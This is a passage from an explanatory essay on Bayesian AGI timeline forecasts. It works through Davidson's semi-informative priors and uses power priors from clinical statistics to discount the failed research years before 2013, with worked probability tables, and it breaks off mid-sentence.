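# Power priors and the discounting of old evidence in forecasts of when AGI will arrive

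## The record of failure and the forecast it gives without a discount

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. This definition comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report on when AGI might arrive. AGI has been a central aim of artificial intelligence research since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, but as of the end of 2026, researchers have not achieved it.

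The longer a project runs without success, the harder it probably is, and the less likely it is to succeed in the next year. Attempts to build AGI have failed for seventy years, but most of those years came before deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which took over the field after 2012. In the 1960s, researchers were running hand-written programs on machines far weaker than a modern phone. A forecaster in 2026 has to decide how much to learn from the failures of those earlier decades.

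Biostatisticians face a similar difficulty when they have a new clinical study of a drug and an old one from another hospital or decade. They can use a power prior, a formula that gives the old data a chosen fraction of their full weight. No published AGI forecast appears to use a power prior by name. To see what a power prior would change, a forecaster first needs the forecast without any discount, in which a failed year from 1965 counts as much as one from 2025.

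### Laplace's rule of succession

In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the possible values of an unknown quantity. The likelihood is how probable the observed evidence would be if each value were the true one. The forecaster multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the total is one. The result is the posterior, the belief the forecaster should hold after seeing the evidence.

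The unknown quantity is p, the chance that one more year of research produces AGI. Suppose for now that p is the same every year. Each year's research then fails with probability 1 − p, and the likelihood of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 10, the probability of seventy straight failures would be about 1 in 1,600. It would be 93% if p were 1 in 1,000, and 99% if p were 1 in 10,000. The record is therefore strong evidence against large values of p but almost no help in choosing between small ones.

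The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used this kind of reasoning to work out how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His prior spread belief evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1, so that a value between 0 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 0.90 and 0.91. With this uniform prior, the chance that the next trial succeeds after S successes in T trials is (S + 1)/(T + 2), which is called the rule of succession. The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations. For n failures and no successes, it gives 1/(n + 2).

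The uniform prior gives implausible forecasts when n is zero. The average of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 is one half, so a forecaster at Dartmouth who used this prior would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of work. Davidson calculates that the chance for the first ten years would have been 91%. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects very rarely succeed in their first year.

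The excess also shrinks slowly. At the end of 2020, after 64 failures, the rule gives 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the sixteen years to the end of 2036. Davidson thinks this is still too high because it still reflects the initial optimism. Under Laplace's rule, the run of failures is the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year, but a sensible person would have had other reasons for doubt before the first failure.

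### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was then told only, once a year, how much effort had gone into AI research and whether AGI existed yet. He asks what probability of AGI that person should hold. The set-up deliberately excludes everything AI systems have achieved but allows some general knowledge about how long ambitious technologies take, which is why he calls the result a semi-informative prior.

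His model needs four inputs. The one that matters most is the first-trial probability, written 1/N, the chance of success that the prior gives to the first trial. Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2. Next comes the number of virtual successes, v, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds to the starting figure. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

and each failure therefore lowers the estimate more when v is small. Take a forecaster who starts at 1/100 and then sees fifty failed years. With v = 0.1 the estimate drops to 1/600, with v = 1 to 1/150, and with v = 10 only to 1/105. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 far too large, since fifty failures are no great surprise to someone who expected a 1% chance each year. He finds the drop to 1/105 too small, because it would require near-certainty in advance about how hard AGI is. He prefers values between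 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1. The choice rests on intuition, though with v = 1 it has a convenient side effect: the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is exactly one half.

The other two inputs determine the number of failures. The regime start-time is the date before which failures are very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Davidson mainly uses 1956, but he also tries dates from 5000 BC to 2000. The trial definition sets the unit of effort. His basic unit is a calendar year, but he also defines a trial as a 1% increase in either the total work of AI researchers so far or the computing power used for the largest AI system.

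Davidson chooses the remaining parameter, N, by looking at four reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect, and asking how often or how soon such things succeed. With v = 1, the chance of success within the first m years is m/(N − 1 + m), so an estimate of that chance gives a value of N. For example, if a quarter of such problems are solved within twenty years, N is 61.

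| Reference class | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | below 1/130 | some |
| Other high-impact technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | little |
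| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

For the first class he lists eleven scientific and engineering successes with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so he tries to allow for them with a conservative figure of 1/300, which corresponds to a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort. The transformative class has only two members, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He assumes that such events come more often when technology in general moves faster, which raises the ceiling to 1/130, far above the tiny annual chance that two events in ten thousand years would otherwise suggest.

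The third class is a check on consistency. If a forecaster gives AGI a decent probability because it is the goal of a scientific field, the goals of other fields should get one too, and the forecaster may end up predicting more transformative inventions per decade than have ever occurred. For the conjectures, AI Impacts, a research group, measured how long notable open problems in mathematics took to solve. This class has the best data of the four but the loosest analogy to AGI. The weights in the table follow Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*.

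From all this he settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value and a lean towards the higher end. He calls each argument fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Any such exercise also risks counting the same evidence twice, because whoever chooses N in 2021 already knows that AGI did not arrive in the twentieth century and may let that knowledge lower the starting figure before the formula lowers it again.

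With calendar years as trials and N = 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4%. Using researcher effort as the trials instead raises it to 8%, and using computing power raises it to 15%, because both were growing fast. Davidson then mixes these versions and gives some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate is 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. A footnote in the copy of Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* on Coefficient Giving's site traces the choice of 2036, which has no technical meaning, to a 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, who had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%.

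Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, gives figures for two nearer dates from the same final distribution: about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050. (The guide also puts Davidson's preferred first-trial probability at 4%. That number is his calendar-year result for 2036, and the first-trial probability behind it is 1/300.)

All of these forecasts are from the start of 2021. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had still not appeared by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. AGI had not appeared by then, but the 4.6% relies on forecasts of research effort and computing power from around 2020.

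### The formula and the forecast at the end of 2026

With calendar years and v = 1 the whole model fits in one line. After n failures the chance of success next year is 1/(N + n), so the chance of failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If next year fails too, there are n + 1 failures on the record, and the chance that the following year fails is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). The chance that m years in a row all fail is the product of m fractions like these. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

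(N − 1 + n) / (N − 1 + n + m)

for no AGI in the next m years. Subtracting this from one gives the chance of AGI within m years:

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

The formula matches two entries in Davidson's table. With 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 more years to the end of 2036, it gives 16/379, or 4.2%, for N = 300, and 16/179, or 8.9%, for N = 100.

Updating the forecast to 2026 adds 14 failed years to the 56 from 1957 to 2012, so n = 70. That leaves 4 years to the end of 2030 and 24 to the end of 2050. The figures below are new calculations that put these counts into the formula; Davidson did not publish them. The last column shows the forecast for 2050 under the same prior with no failures counted.

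| First-trial probability | Chance per year after 70 failures | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2050 | By end of 2050, no failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 96.0% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 3.3% | 16.8% | 32.9% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 2.3% | 12.4% | 19.5% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 2.3% |

For N = 100, at the top of Davidson's range, the undiscounted forecast is 2.3% by 2030 and 12.4% by 2050. Seventy failures have cut the annual chance from 1/100 to 1/170. For N = 1,000, they have hardly changed it, and the forecast for 2050 is within 0.2 percentage points of what it would have been with no failures. Someone who thought from the start that AGI would take many centuries expected seventy years without it, so those years barely change their forecast.

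Davidson concludes from this that past failures to build AGI cannot on their own justify a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036, although people often argue that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long and failed. In his model, the failures do lower very confident forecasts, and they tend to keep the probability for 2036 below about 15%. A forecast of 1% comes mainly from starting at something like 1/1,000.

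The gap between the last two columns is the effect of all the failures, old and new, so discounting the old ones can raise the 2050 forecast by at most that gap. The gap is 1.3 percentage points for N = 300 and about seven for N = 100. N = 100 is a good main worked case because it lies within Davidson's range, towards the end he leans to, and because the treatment of the old record makes a visible difference there.

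The choice of v also has some effect on the forecast, and the effect is larger at longer range. With N = 100 and v = 0.5, the bottom of the range Davidson favours for v, the forecast falls to 1.6% by 2030 and 8.8% by 2050.

These numbers are based on only one piece of evidence, the record of failure, so they are not all-things-considered forecasts. When Davidson wrote, expert surveys already gave higher probabilities for the coming decades, and he advised readers who trusted the surveys to move towards them. He also warned that his model gave too much probability to the next few years, because it did not account for how far the best systems of 2020 plainly were from AGI. In 2026, leaving out the capabilities of current systems may well make the model's near-term probabilities too low. Isolating the record of failure is an advantage, however, for studying how to weight it.

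### What counts as a trial

A reader may reasonably ask what the "first trial" was. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where one commenter rejected the idea. The commenter argued that there was no clear-cut first trial of AGI, that it has no sensible probability, and that any probability someone assigns to it has no bearing on whether later trials succeed. The commenter therefore considered the prior not even semi-informative.

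Davidson responds to this kind of worry in an appendix, where he argues that a forecaster can drop the trials and consider only the total effort that AGI will need. Each choice of N and v corresponds to a beta-geometric probability distribution over that total, and the forecast depends on this distribution. When v = 1, the chance that AGI needs more than n years of effort is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). Setting N = 100 therefore means assuming that AGI is as likely as not to take more than 99 years of work. A forecaster can agree or disagree with that assumption directly, without referring to a first trial.

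The forecasting formula also follows from it. Dividing the chance that AGI needs more than n + m years by the chance that it needs more than n gives (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m), the same expression as the chain of failures gave. So the forecast does not require the first year of AI research to have been a well-defined experiment, and the commenter is right that it was not.

The forecast does depend on the shape of the distribution, and Davidson tried a few alternatives. If the yearly chance of AGI arriving started at 1/100 in 1956 and stayed there instead of declining, the probability of AGI by 2036 would be 16%, compared with 8.9% in his model. With a starting chance of 1/300, the figures are 5.3% and 4.2%. He expects any reasonable alternative with similar starting beliefs to give a result within a factor of two of his own, but concedes that the argument for this is not watertight.

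Laplace's rule also makes the forecast depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length, because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long that trial lasts. Davidson reports that the rule gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first ten years if a trial lasts one year, 83% if it lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts one month.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show the same fault in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, using an imaginary region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and gets a probability of 2/3 that the next decade will also be quiet. A colleague treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. If the decade is divided into k equal trials, the probability is (k + 1)/(2k + 1), which approaches 1/2 as k grows.

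Their remedy is to let the slices shrink to nothing. After T years without a success, the chance of none in a further t years becomes

1 / (1 + t/T)

Sevilla and Erdil also derive the formula above another way. They treat successes as arriving at random at some unknown average rate, and look for a prior over that rate that stays the same whether one measures time in days or in years. Only the prior with density proportional to one over the rate has this property. If the record contains no successes, however, the resulting posterior does not add up to a finite total. Adding one virtual success fixes this and gives the same formula, but they acknowledge that it also makes low rates unlikely by assumption.

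For AGI, with T = 70, the corrected rule gives 5.4% by 2030 and 25.5% by 2050. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave 5.3% and 25.3%, so the correction barely matters after seventy years, though it matters more for shorter records. If a forecaster discarded everything before 2013 and applied the corrected rule to the remaining 14 years, the chance of AGI by 2050 would rise to 24/38, or 63%. The corrected rule is Davidson's formula with N − 1 set to zero, so it contains no initial belief about how hard AGI is, and nothing else keeps the forecast low when the record is short. With N = 100, the same 14 years give 17.5%.

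Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule in this situation, where the observation period is short and there is prior reason to expect a long wait. They point readers instead to Davidson's approach, which they consider a solid choice when suitable reference classes exist, though they would like a more rigorous argument for the number of virtual successes. Because discounting the old era deliberately shortens the record, Davidson's prior is the safer one to combine with a discount.

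His model also avoids the problem of units if the forecaster fixes the median effort in years and derives the first-trial probability from it. A median of 99 years is 1,188 months, so with monthly trials N becomes 1,189. Every term in the formula grows by a factor of twelve, so the forecast does not change.

### Why the old era ends in 2012

The LessWrong commenter's second complaint, which is harder to answer, was that the model keeps p constant, whereas the chance of success for real inventions seems to change over time. The commenter argued that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. They had no chance of success because they lacked the materials and the theory of electricity. The chance rose during the nineteenth century as these prerequisites were met, and by Edison's time there were dozens of working designs.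 Another commenter took Edison as evidence that p is constant, since he tried thousands of plant materials as filaments and any of them might have worked. The reply was that Edison's search covered only the end of a much longer effort.

Davidson accepts that a constant p is unrealistic. He built models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence before AGI arrives. These give much lower probabilities for the early years, but after a few decades their probabilities are within a factor of two of those from his simple model, because the forecaster in these models does not know how many steps are left and there may be only one.

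That answer works for a forecaster who doesn't know where the field stands, but less well for one who believes that a particular prerequisite, such as cheap computing power or a method of learning from data, was missing until recently. For that forecaster, the AI researchers of the 1960s resemble the Greek inventors more than they resemble Edison, and their failure is weak evidence about the chance of success today. Davidson's regime start-time allows for this only by ignoring every year before the start and counting every later year in full. Someone who thinks the early decades were partly informative needs to give them partial weight, and must first decide which years they include.

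The worked examples here set the boundary at the end of 2012 because the field's main method and its resources both changed after that. That autumn AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers moved to deep learning over the next few years. Spending on computing power for the largest training runs also rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, according to Davidson, who mentions this while forecasting future spending and does not propose 2012 as a boundary.

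Still, drawing the line at 2012 is a judgement, and the division isn't clean. Researchers were already training neural networks with recognisably modern methods in the 1980s, so some of the failure before 2012 was that of an earlier, weaker version of the present approach. The choice of date also relies partly on hindsight, since 2012 stands out only because of what deep learning later achieved.

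Other start dates are defensible. Davidson uses 2000 as his late start-time because computing power comparable to that of the human brain first became affordable around then. That date suits someone who thinks inadequate hardware was the obstacle to AGI. A forecaster more impressed by language models might choose 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind those models, or 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly a third of the 10²⁴ or so that, by Davidson's rough estimate, a human brain performs in its first thirty years.

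Without a discount, the choice of boundary between the old and new eras has no effect, because only the total of 70 failures enters the formula. With a discount, the effect is modest. In the most extreme case, where the old era gets zero weight and N = 100, moving the boundary from the end of 2000 to the end of 2020 reduces the failures counted from 26 to 6 and raises the chance of AGI by 2050 from 16.1% to 18.6%.

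## Applying a fixed discount with a power prior

A power prior is a formula biostatisticians use to give old data partial weight. A forecaster can use it to give the years before 2013 any weight from zero to full.

### An earlier trial that resembles the current one

Before a new clinical trial, someone has often tested the same drug, or a close variant, on a somewhat different group of patients. Those earlier results can help when the new trial is small. Ibrahim and Chen (2000) give an example from animal testing in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*. Four of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a particular tumour, compared with none of 50 unexposed animals. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.12 on a standard test). But the four cases become statistically significant if a long series of past experiments shows that unexposed animals of the same strain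 almost never get this tumour.

Adding old data at full weight is risky when they conflict with new data. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn in *From priors to performance*, a tutorial on these methods, that such indiscriminate use can bias the estimate and produce more false positives. They also cite guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that allows analysts to give earlier data less weight than current data.

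A large old study can also outweigh a small new one. Ibrahim and Chen's main medical example is a trial of the HIV drug AZT in 183 patients with inherited clotting disorders. An earlier trial compared AZT with a placebo in 823 people who had low counts of an immune cell. If the two trials were pooled at full weight, the old patients would outnumber the new ones by more than four to one. The ratio in the AGI record is four to one, with 56 failures from the old era and 14 from the new.

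Ibrahim and Chen's solution is to raise the likelihood of the old data to a power, a0, before multiplying it by the initial prior:

power prior ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a0 × initial prior

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the result needs rescaling to make the total probability one. The analyst then multiplies this prior by the likelihood of the new data, at full weight.

If a0 is 0, the old likelihood becomes a constant factor of 1 and only the initial prior remains. If a0 is 1, the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the old data count as much as the new. Values in between give the old data partial weight. Ibrahim and Chen do not use values above 1, which would make an old patient count for more than a new one.

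In the AZT example, the conclusion depended on the weight. Ibrahim and Chen treated the weight, a0, as uncertain and tried five settings, which gave the old trial average weights from 0.02 to 0.53. At the lowest average weight, the estimated effect of AZT on the log-odds of death or disease progression was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.57. That interval includes zero, so AZT might have had no effect. At the highest, the estimate was −0.36, and the interval, from −0.72 to −0.01, was the only one of the five to exclude zero, though only just.

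Ibrahim and Chen describe the intervals as fairly robust to moderate changes in the weight. Their widths are, but a doctor asking whether the drug worked would have read the result differently at a weight of 0.53 than at 0.26. They recommend using several settings rather than one, including some that give the old data little weight and some that give it a lot.

### Old failures as fractions of a failure

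Davidson's model suits a power prior well because the algebra stays simple. His initial prior is a Beta distribution, which describes an unknown number between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that work like counts of successes and failures. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the prior has N − 1 virtual failures and is written Beta(1, N − 1).

The likelihood of 56 failures in a row is (1 − p)^56, where p is the annual chance of AGI. Raising this to the power a0 gives (1 − p)^(56a0), the likelihood of 56 × a0 failures. Multiplying by the initial prior adds the exponents, so the power prior is Beta(1, N − 1 + 56a0). The 14 failures from 2013 to 2026 add 14 to the second parameter, so the posterior is Beta(1, N − 1 + 56a0 + 14).

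*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the general version of this rule for any yes-or-no data, in which the analyst adds a0 times the old successes to the first parameter and a0 times the old failures to the second. AI research has no old successes to add, so the first parameter stays at 1.

The chance of no AGI in the next m years is the average of (1 − p)^m over the posterior. For a Beta(1, b) distribution this average is b/(b + m), whether or not b is a whole number. The chance of AGI within m years is therefore

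m / (N − 1 + 56a0 + 14 + m)

When a0 is 1, this is the undiscounted formula with 70 failures.

The discounted old record is equivalent to 56 × a0 years at full weight, a number called the effective years. Biostatisticians have an equivalent idea, the effective sample size. *hdbayes* (Alt, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software package for power priors, explains it as the number of observations a prior is "worth". Chen and colleagues note that multiplying a0 by the old sample size gives only an approximation for regression models in general. In the Beta model the result is exact because failures add up.

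The figures below are new calculations using N = 100 and a0 = 0.25, so four failed years before 2013 count as much as one failed year since.

| Evidence counted so far | Failures, imaginary and real | Chance of AGI in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial prior only | 99 | 1/100 |
| Old era at quarter weight (14 effective years) | 113 | 1/114 |
| New era at full weight (14 years) | 127 | 1/128 |

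The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 4/(127 + 4), or 3.1%, and the chance by the end of 2050 is 24/(127 + 24), or 15.9%. Without a discount they were 2.3% and 12.4%. With this a0, the old era happens to have the same total weight as the new one.

Ignoring the old era would give a 17.5% probability of AGI by 2050. Counting it in full lowers that by 5.1 percentage points, and counting it at quarter weight lowers it by 1.6 points, about a third as much. This is more than a quarter of the full reduction because the first few failures lower the estimate more than later ones do.

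Discounting failures always raises this forecast, but discounts in medicine don't usually work this way. When Ibrahim and Chen simulated an old study of 200 observations, a lower weight flattened the prior but left its peak almost where it was, so the analyst became less certain without leaning towards a higher or lower value. With an unbroken run of failures, the peak is at p = 0, so a lower weight can only spread probability towards higher values of p, which raises the forecast. For N = 100, the initial prior gives a 13.5% probability that p is above 1 in 50. Including the old era at full weight cuts this to 4.4%, while including it at quarter weight cuts it only to 10.2%.

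A forecaster could also weaken the effect of failures by raising v, the number of virtual successes, since Davidson's formula divides the number of failures by v. But that would discount a failure in 2025 just as much as one in 1965, whereas a0 applies only to the old era.

### Several eras with different weights

A single weight for the whole old era may seem crude, because the era was not uniform. Ibrahim and Chen allow each old study to have its own weight. The analyst raises each study's likelihood to its own power, then multiplies the results by the initial prior. In an AGI forecast, the analyst adds up the effective years from each era.

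Suppose a forecaster divides the old era at the end of 1986, the year David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which is still used to train neural networks. The forecaster gives the 30 years up to then a weight of 0.1 and the 26 years from 1987 to 2012 a weight of 0.5. The two periods contribute 3 and 13 effective years, or 16 in all. With N = 100, the forecast probability of AGI is 3.0% by 2030 and 15.7% by 2050.

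A single weight of 0.286 on all 56 years would also give 16 effective years and the same forecast. Dividing the years into eras with different weights affects the forecast only by changing the total number of effective years, because AGI did not arrive in any era. In medicine, moving weight from a trial in which the drug worked to one in which it failed would change the answer even if the total stayed the same. Dividing the old era may still help a forecaster choose the weights, since the relevance of the 1960s and the 1990s is easier to judge separately than together.

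### A start date is an all-or-nothing weight

Davidson's regime start-time is a discount that gives evidence from before the start a weight of 0 and evidence from after it a weight of 1. In his comparison of start dates, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19% when N = 50, and from 9% to 12% when N = 100.

The power prior formula reproduces these figures. Davidson was forecasting the 16 years from the end of 2020. Of the 64 failures by then, 44 came before the end of 2000 and 20 after. In the table below, a weight of 1 on the first 44 years corresponds to his 1956 start, and a weight of 0 to his 2000 start. The middle column is a new calculation for a forecaster who gives those years half weight.

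| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, weight 1 on 1957–2000 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12.4% | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The treatment of old years hardly matters when N is 300 but matters a good deal when N is 50. It also matters more for some other definitions of a trial. With the high first-trial probability, Davidson finds that the later start raises his forecast from 9% to 12% when trials are calendar years, and from 15% to 25% when they are units of researchers' work.

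Davidson splits his initial weight between two start dates. His central estimate puts 85% on 1956 and 15% on 2000, and his high-end estimate puts 20% on 1956 and 80% on 2000. He is unsure whether the early years should count in full or not at all, so he averages the forecasts from the two possibilities. Someone who uses a power prior with a weight of one half instead believes that each of those years counts for half a year. Two forecasters with the same doubts about the 1960s could reasonably describe them in either way.

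### Whether a fractional likelihood is legitimate

Under Bayes' theorem, a forecaster who accepts the model and learns that 56 years have passed without AGI must multiply the prior by (1 − p)^56. Raising this likelihood to the power of one quarter gives (1 − p)^14, and using that instead is not ordinary conditioning on the evidence.

For most data, the fractional terms are not probabilities. A fair coin lands heads or tails with probability 0.5 each. Raising both numbers to the power 0.25 gives 0.84 each, which add up to 1.68 instead of the 1 that probabilities require. So when an analyst discounts a trial in which some patients recovered and others did not, the result is not in general the probability of any data under any version of the original model.

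The standard defence comes from Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha (2003), in *On Optimality Properties of the Power Prior*. They consider two extreme posteriors: A, which ignores the old data, and B, which pools old and new at full weight. An analyst who wants a compromise could look for the distribution g that is as close as possible to both. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(g‖A), which is the average of ln(g/A) when the unknown quantity follows g. It is zero when g and A are identical and positive otherwise. Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha proved that, for a fixed a0, the posterior from the power prior is the g that minimises

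(1 − a0) × KL(g‖A) + a0 × KL(g‖B)

We can prove this by writing the sum as the average under g of ln g − (1 − a0) ln A − a0 ln B. Apart from a constant, this is the divergence between g and the distribution proportional to A^(1−a0) × B^a0, so it is smallest when g is that distribution. A and B each contain the initial prior and the new likelihood once, and B also contains the old likelihood. The product therefore contains the initial prior and the new likelihood once each and the old likelihood to the power a0, which is the formula for the posterior under a power prior.

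In the worked case, A is Beta(1, 113) and B is Beta(1, 169). At a0 = 0.25, the second parameter of the compromise is three quarters of 113 plus one quarter of 169, or 127, the same figure found above by counting failures.

In *The Power Prior*, a 2015 review, Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues call this result a strong motivation for using the method. They add that the power prior is "100% efficient" at processing information in the economist Arnold Zellner's sense, which means roughly that no information is lost or invented between input and output. But this measure counts the information in the old data only after it has been multiplied by a0.

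The theorem therefore justifies the form of the compromise and leaves a0 itself open. It holds for every value from 0 to 1, so a forecaster who picks 0.9 is as "optimal" as one who picks 0.1. Nor can anyone choose a0 by making the weighted sum as small as possible. At a0 = 0 the best g is A, and at a0 = 1 it is B. The sum is zero in both cases and positive in between, so the procedure would always recommend one of the extremes. The review acknowledges that a0 requires a subjective choice and recommends trying several values, always including 0 and 1. (One way to inform the choice uses a link to hierarchical models, which Chen and Ibrahim (2006) derive in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*.)

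The result also depends on using KL divergence. Kimura and Bondell (2025), in *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data*, object that this measure makes the posterior sensitive to outliers and to conflict between old and new data. They replace it with the wider family of α-divergences and derive the best compromise for each one. For yes-or-no data, this compromise is generally no longer a Beta distribution, so the simple rule of adding fractional failures no longer applies.

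The change makes little difference for AGI forecasts. One member of the family leads to a plain weighted average of the two extreme posteriors, much like Davidson's averaging over start dates. With N = 100, three quarters of the weight on A and one quarter on B, that average gives a 16.2% chance of AGI by 2050, compared with 15.9% from the power prior. Both give 3.1% by 2030. Conflict between old and new data is also less of a concern than in medicine, because both eras consist entirely of failures.

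An analyst who gives a fractional weight to old data that need no discount will claim less certainty than the data support. Ibrahim and colleagues show this for linear regression with normally distributed errors, assuming that the old and new studies share the same true values. A 95% interval then covers the truth exactly 95% of the time if the weight a0 is 0 or 1, and more often for values in between, with the highest coverage at 0.5. The theorem does not guarantee at least 95% coverage when the two studies' true values differ, which is the case that leads people to discount in the first place.

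The power prior has a more direct justification when the record contains only failures, as the AGI record does. The problem with the coin came from having two outcomes to discount. Suppose each year before 2013 had the same chance of producing AGI as a quarter of a year does now. If a full year now fails with probability 1 − p, each of those earlier years failed with probability (1 − p)^0.25, and all 56 failed with probability (1 − p)^14. Under this assumption, ordinary conditioning gives exactly the same answer as the power prior. If p is 1 in 100, each earlier year had about a 1 in 400 chance of producing AGI.

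This means a0 is roughly the chance of success in an old year divided by the chance in a new one. The forecaster has to believe that this ratio is fixed, whatever the present chance is. That is reasonable for someone who thinks early researchers were working on the right problem with fewer people and slower machines. It suits less well someone who thinks that either an essential ingredient was missing, so that success was impossible, or nothing essential was missing and the old years were as good a test as recent ones. Averaging the forecast that ignores the old years with the one that counts them fully would represent that view better.

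Xie (2025) worked on a headache drug trial that compared a combination of two drugs with one of them alone. Eleven experts had predicted, on average, that the combination would help an extra 15.9% of patients, and the trial data suggested 10.3%. A full Bayesian analysis combined the two and arrived at 20.1%, higher than either source. In *Discussion of “Power Priors for Leveraging Historical Data”*, a comment on a review published in the *Journal of Data Science* in January 2025, Xie doubts that power priors can fully solve this problem.

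This can happen when a model has several unknown quantities. In the headache trial, the researchers had prior information about the combination's benefit and the single drug's success rate, but none about how the success rates in the two groups were related. Xie thinks power priors may be more flexible than the priors his team used, and he stresses checking how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

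This paradox does not affect the discounted AGI forecast because the forecast has only one unknown, p. For any a0, the forecast for 2050 with N = 100 stays between 12.4% and 17.5%. A model with separate annual chances of success for the old and new eras would have two unknowns, and the forecaster would need a prior belief about how closely they are related.

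## Choosing the size of the discount

A forecaster who adopts a power prior must choose a0, the weight on the 56 failed years before 2013. The forecaster can base it on judgement, records of the people and computing power that went into AI, an assumed difference between the two eras, or the statistics of forecast error. Depending on the method and its assumptions, a0 can range from nearly 0 to 1. The weights below for the years since 1956 are new calculations, because the published work applies these methods to other data.

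### Asking how many recent years the old record is worth

People who know AI research well can compare years more easily than exponents, and may have no opinion on whether a likelihood deserves an exponent of 0.2 or 0.4. The forecaster can instead estimate how many more years of work at the field's present pace, if nobody builds AGI, would be as informative about the difficulty of AGI as the whole record from 1957 to 2012. Dividing that number by 56 gives a0. An answer of 5 years gives a weight of 0.09, 14 years gives 0.25, and 28 years gives 0.5.

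The comparison is exact because Davidson's formula depends only on the weighted total of failures, but checking the answer against particular decades is still useful. An answer of 14 years means that an average old year had about a quarter of the present chance of success. Someone who believes that research before 1987 had no chance of success must assign all 14 effective years to the 26 years from 1987 to 2012, giving each a weight of 0.54. If that weight seems too high for the 1990s, the answer should be lower than 14.

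The trouble with this method is that we have no way to show that an answer is wrong. Two well-informed people might say 3 years and 40 years, which give weights of 0.05 and 0.71. Hindsight probably also lowers the answers. Many of the people who wrote reasoning programs by hand in the 1970s had good reasons to think the approach was not a dead end, though it is easy to dismiss it as one in 2026.

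### Counting people and computing power

A forecaster can rely less on opinion by weighting each year by its inputs. Davidson did this for the years before AI research existed, in response to a hypothetical objection that people have been trying to automate their work since society began, so the count of failures should start in 5000 BC. If each calendar year counts as one trial, that start date lowers the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, even with a first-trial probability of 1/50.

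Davidson considers this update far too strong, because technology changed much more slowly in the ancient world. He therefore gives ancient years less weight, using three measures, each scaled so that the years from 1956 to 2020 have an average weight of 1. The third column below is a new calculation that divides his totals by the roughly 6,955 calendar years involved.

| Measure used to weight each year | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | Average weight of a year | AGI by 2036 (N = 100) |
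|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 168 | 0.024 | 4.6% |
| Growth of the world economy | 220 | 0.032 | 4.0% |
| Technological progress, from growth in French income per person | 139 | 0.020 | 5.0% |
| Years before 1956 ignored | 0 | 0 | 8.9% |

Even with weights of 2% or 3%, the ancient years cut the forecast roughly in half because there are so many of them. A long record can therefore have a lot of influence despite a low a0, which is another reason to think in effective years. Davidson adds that the measures lower in his list are more relevant to AGI but harder to estimate for the distant past.

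The same approach can separate the two eras of AI research. Davidson bases the researcher-year version of his model, in which a trial is a 1% increase in total research so far, on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

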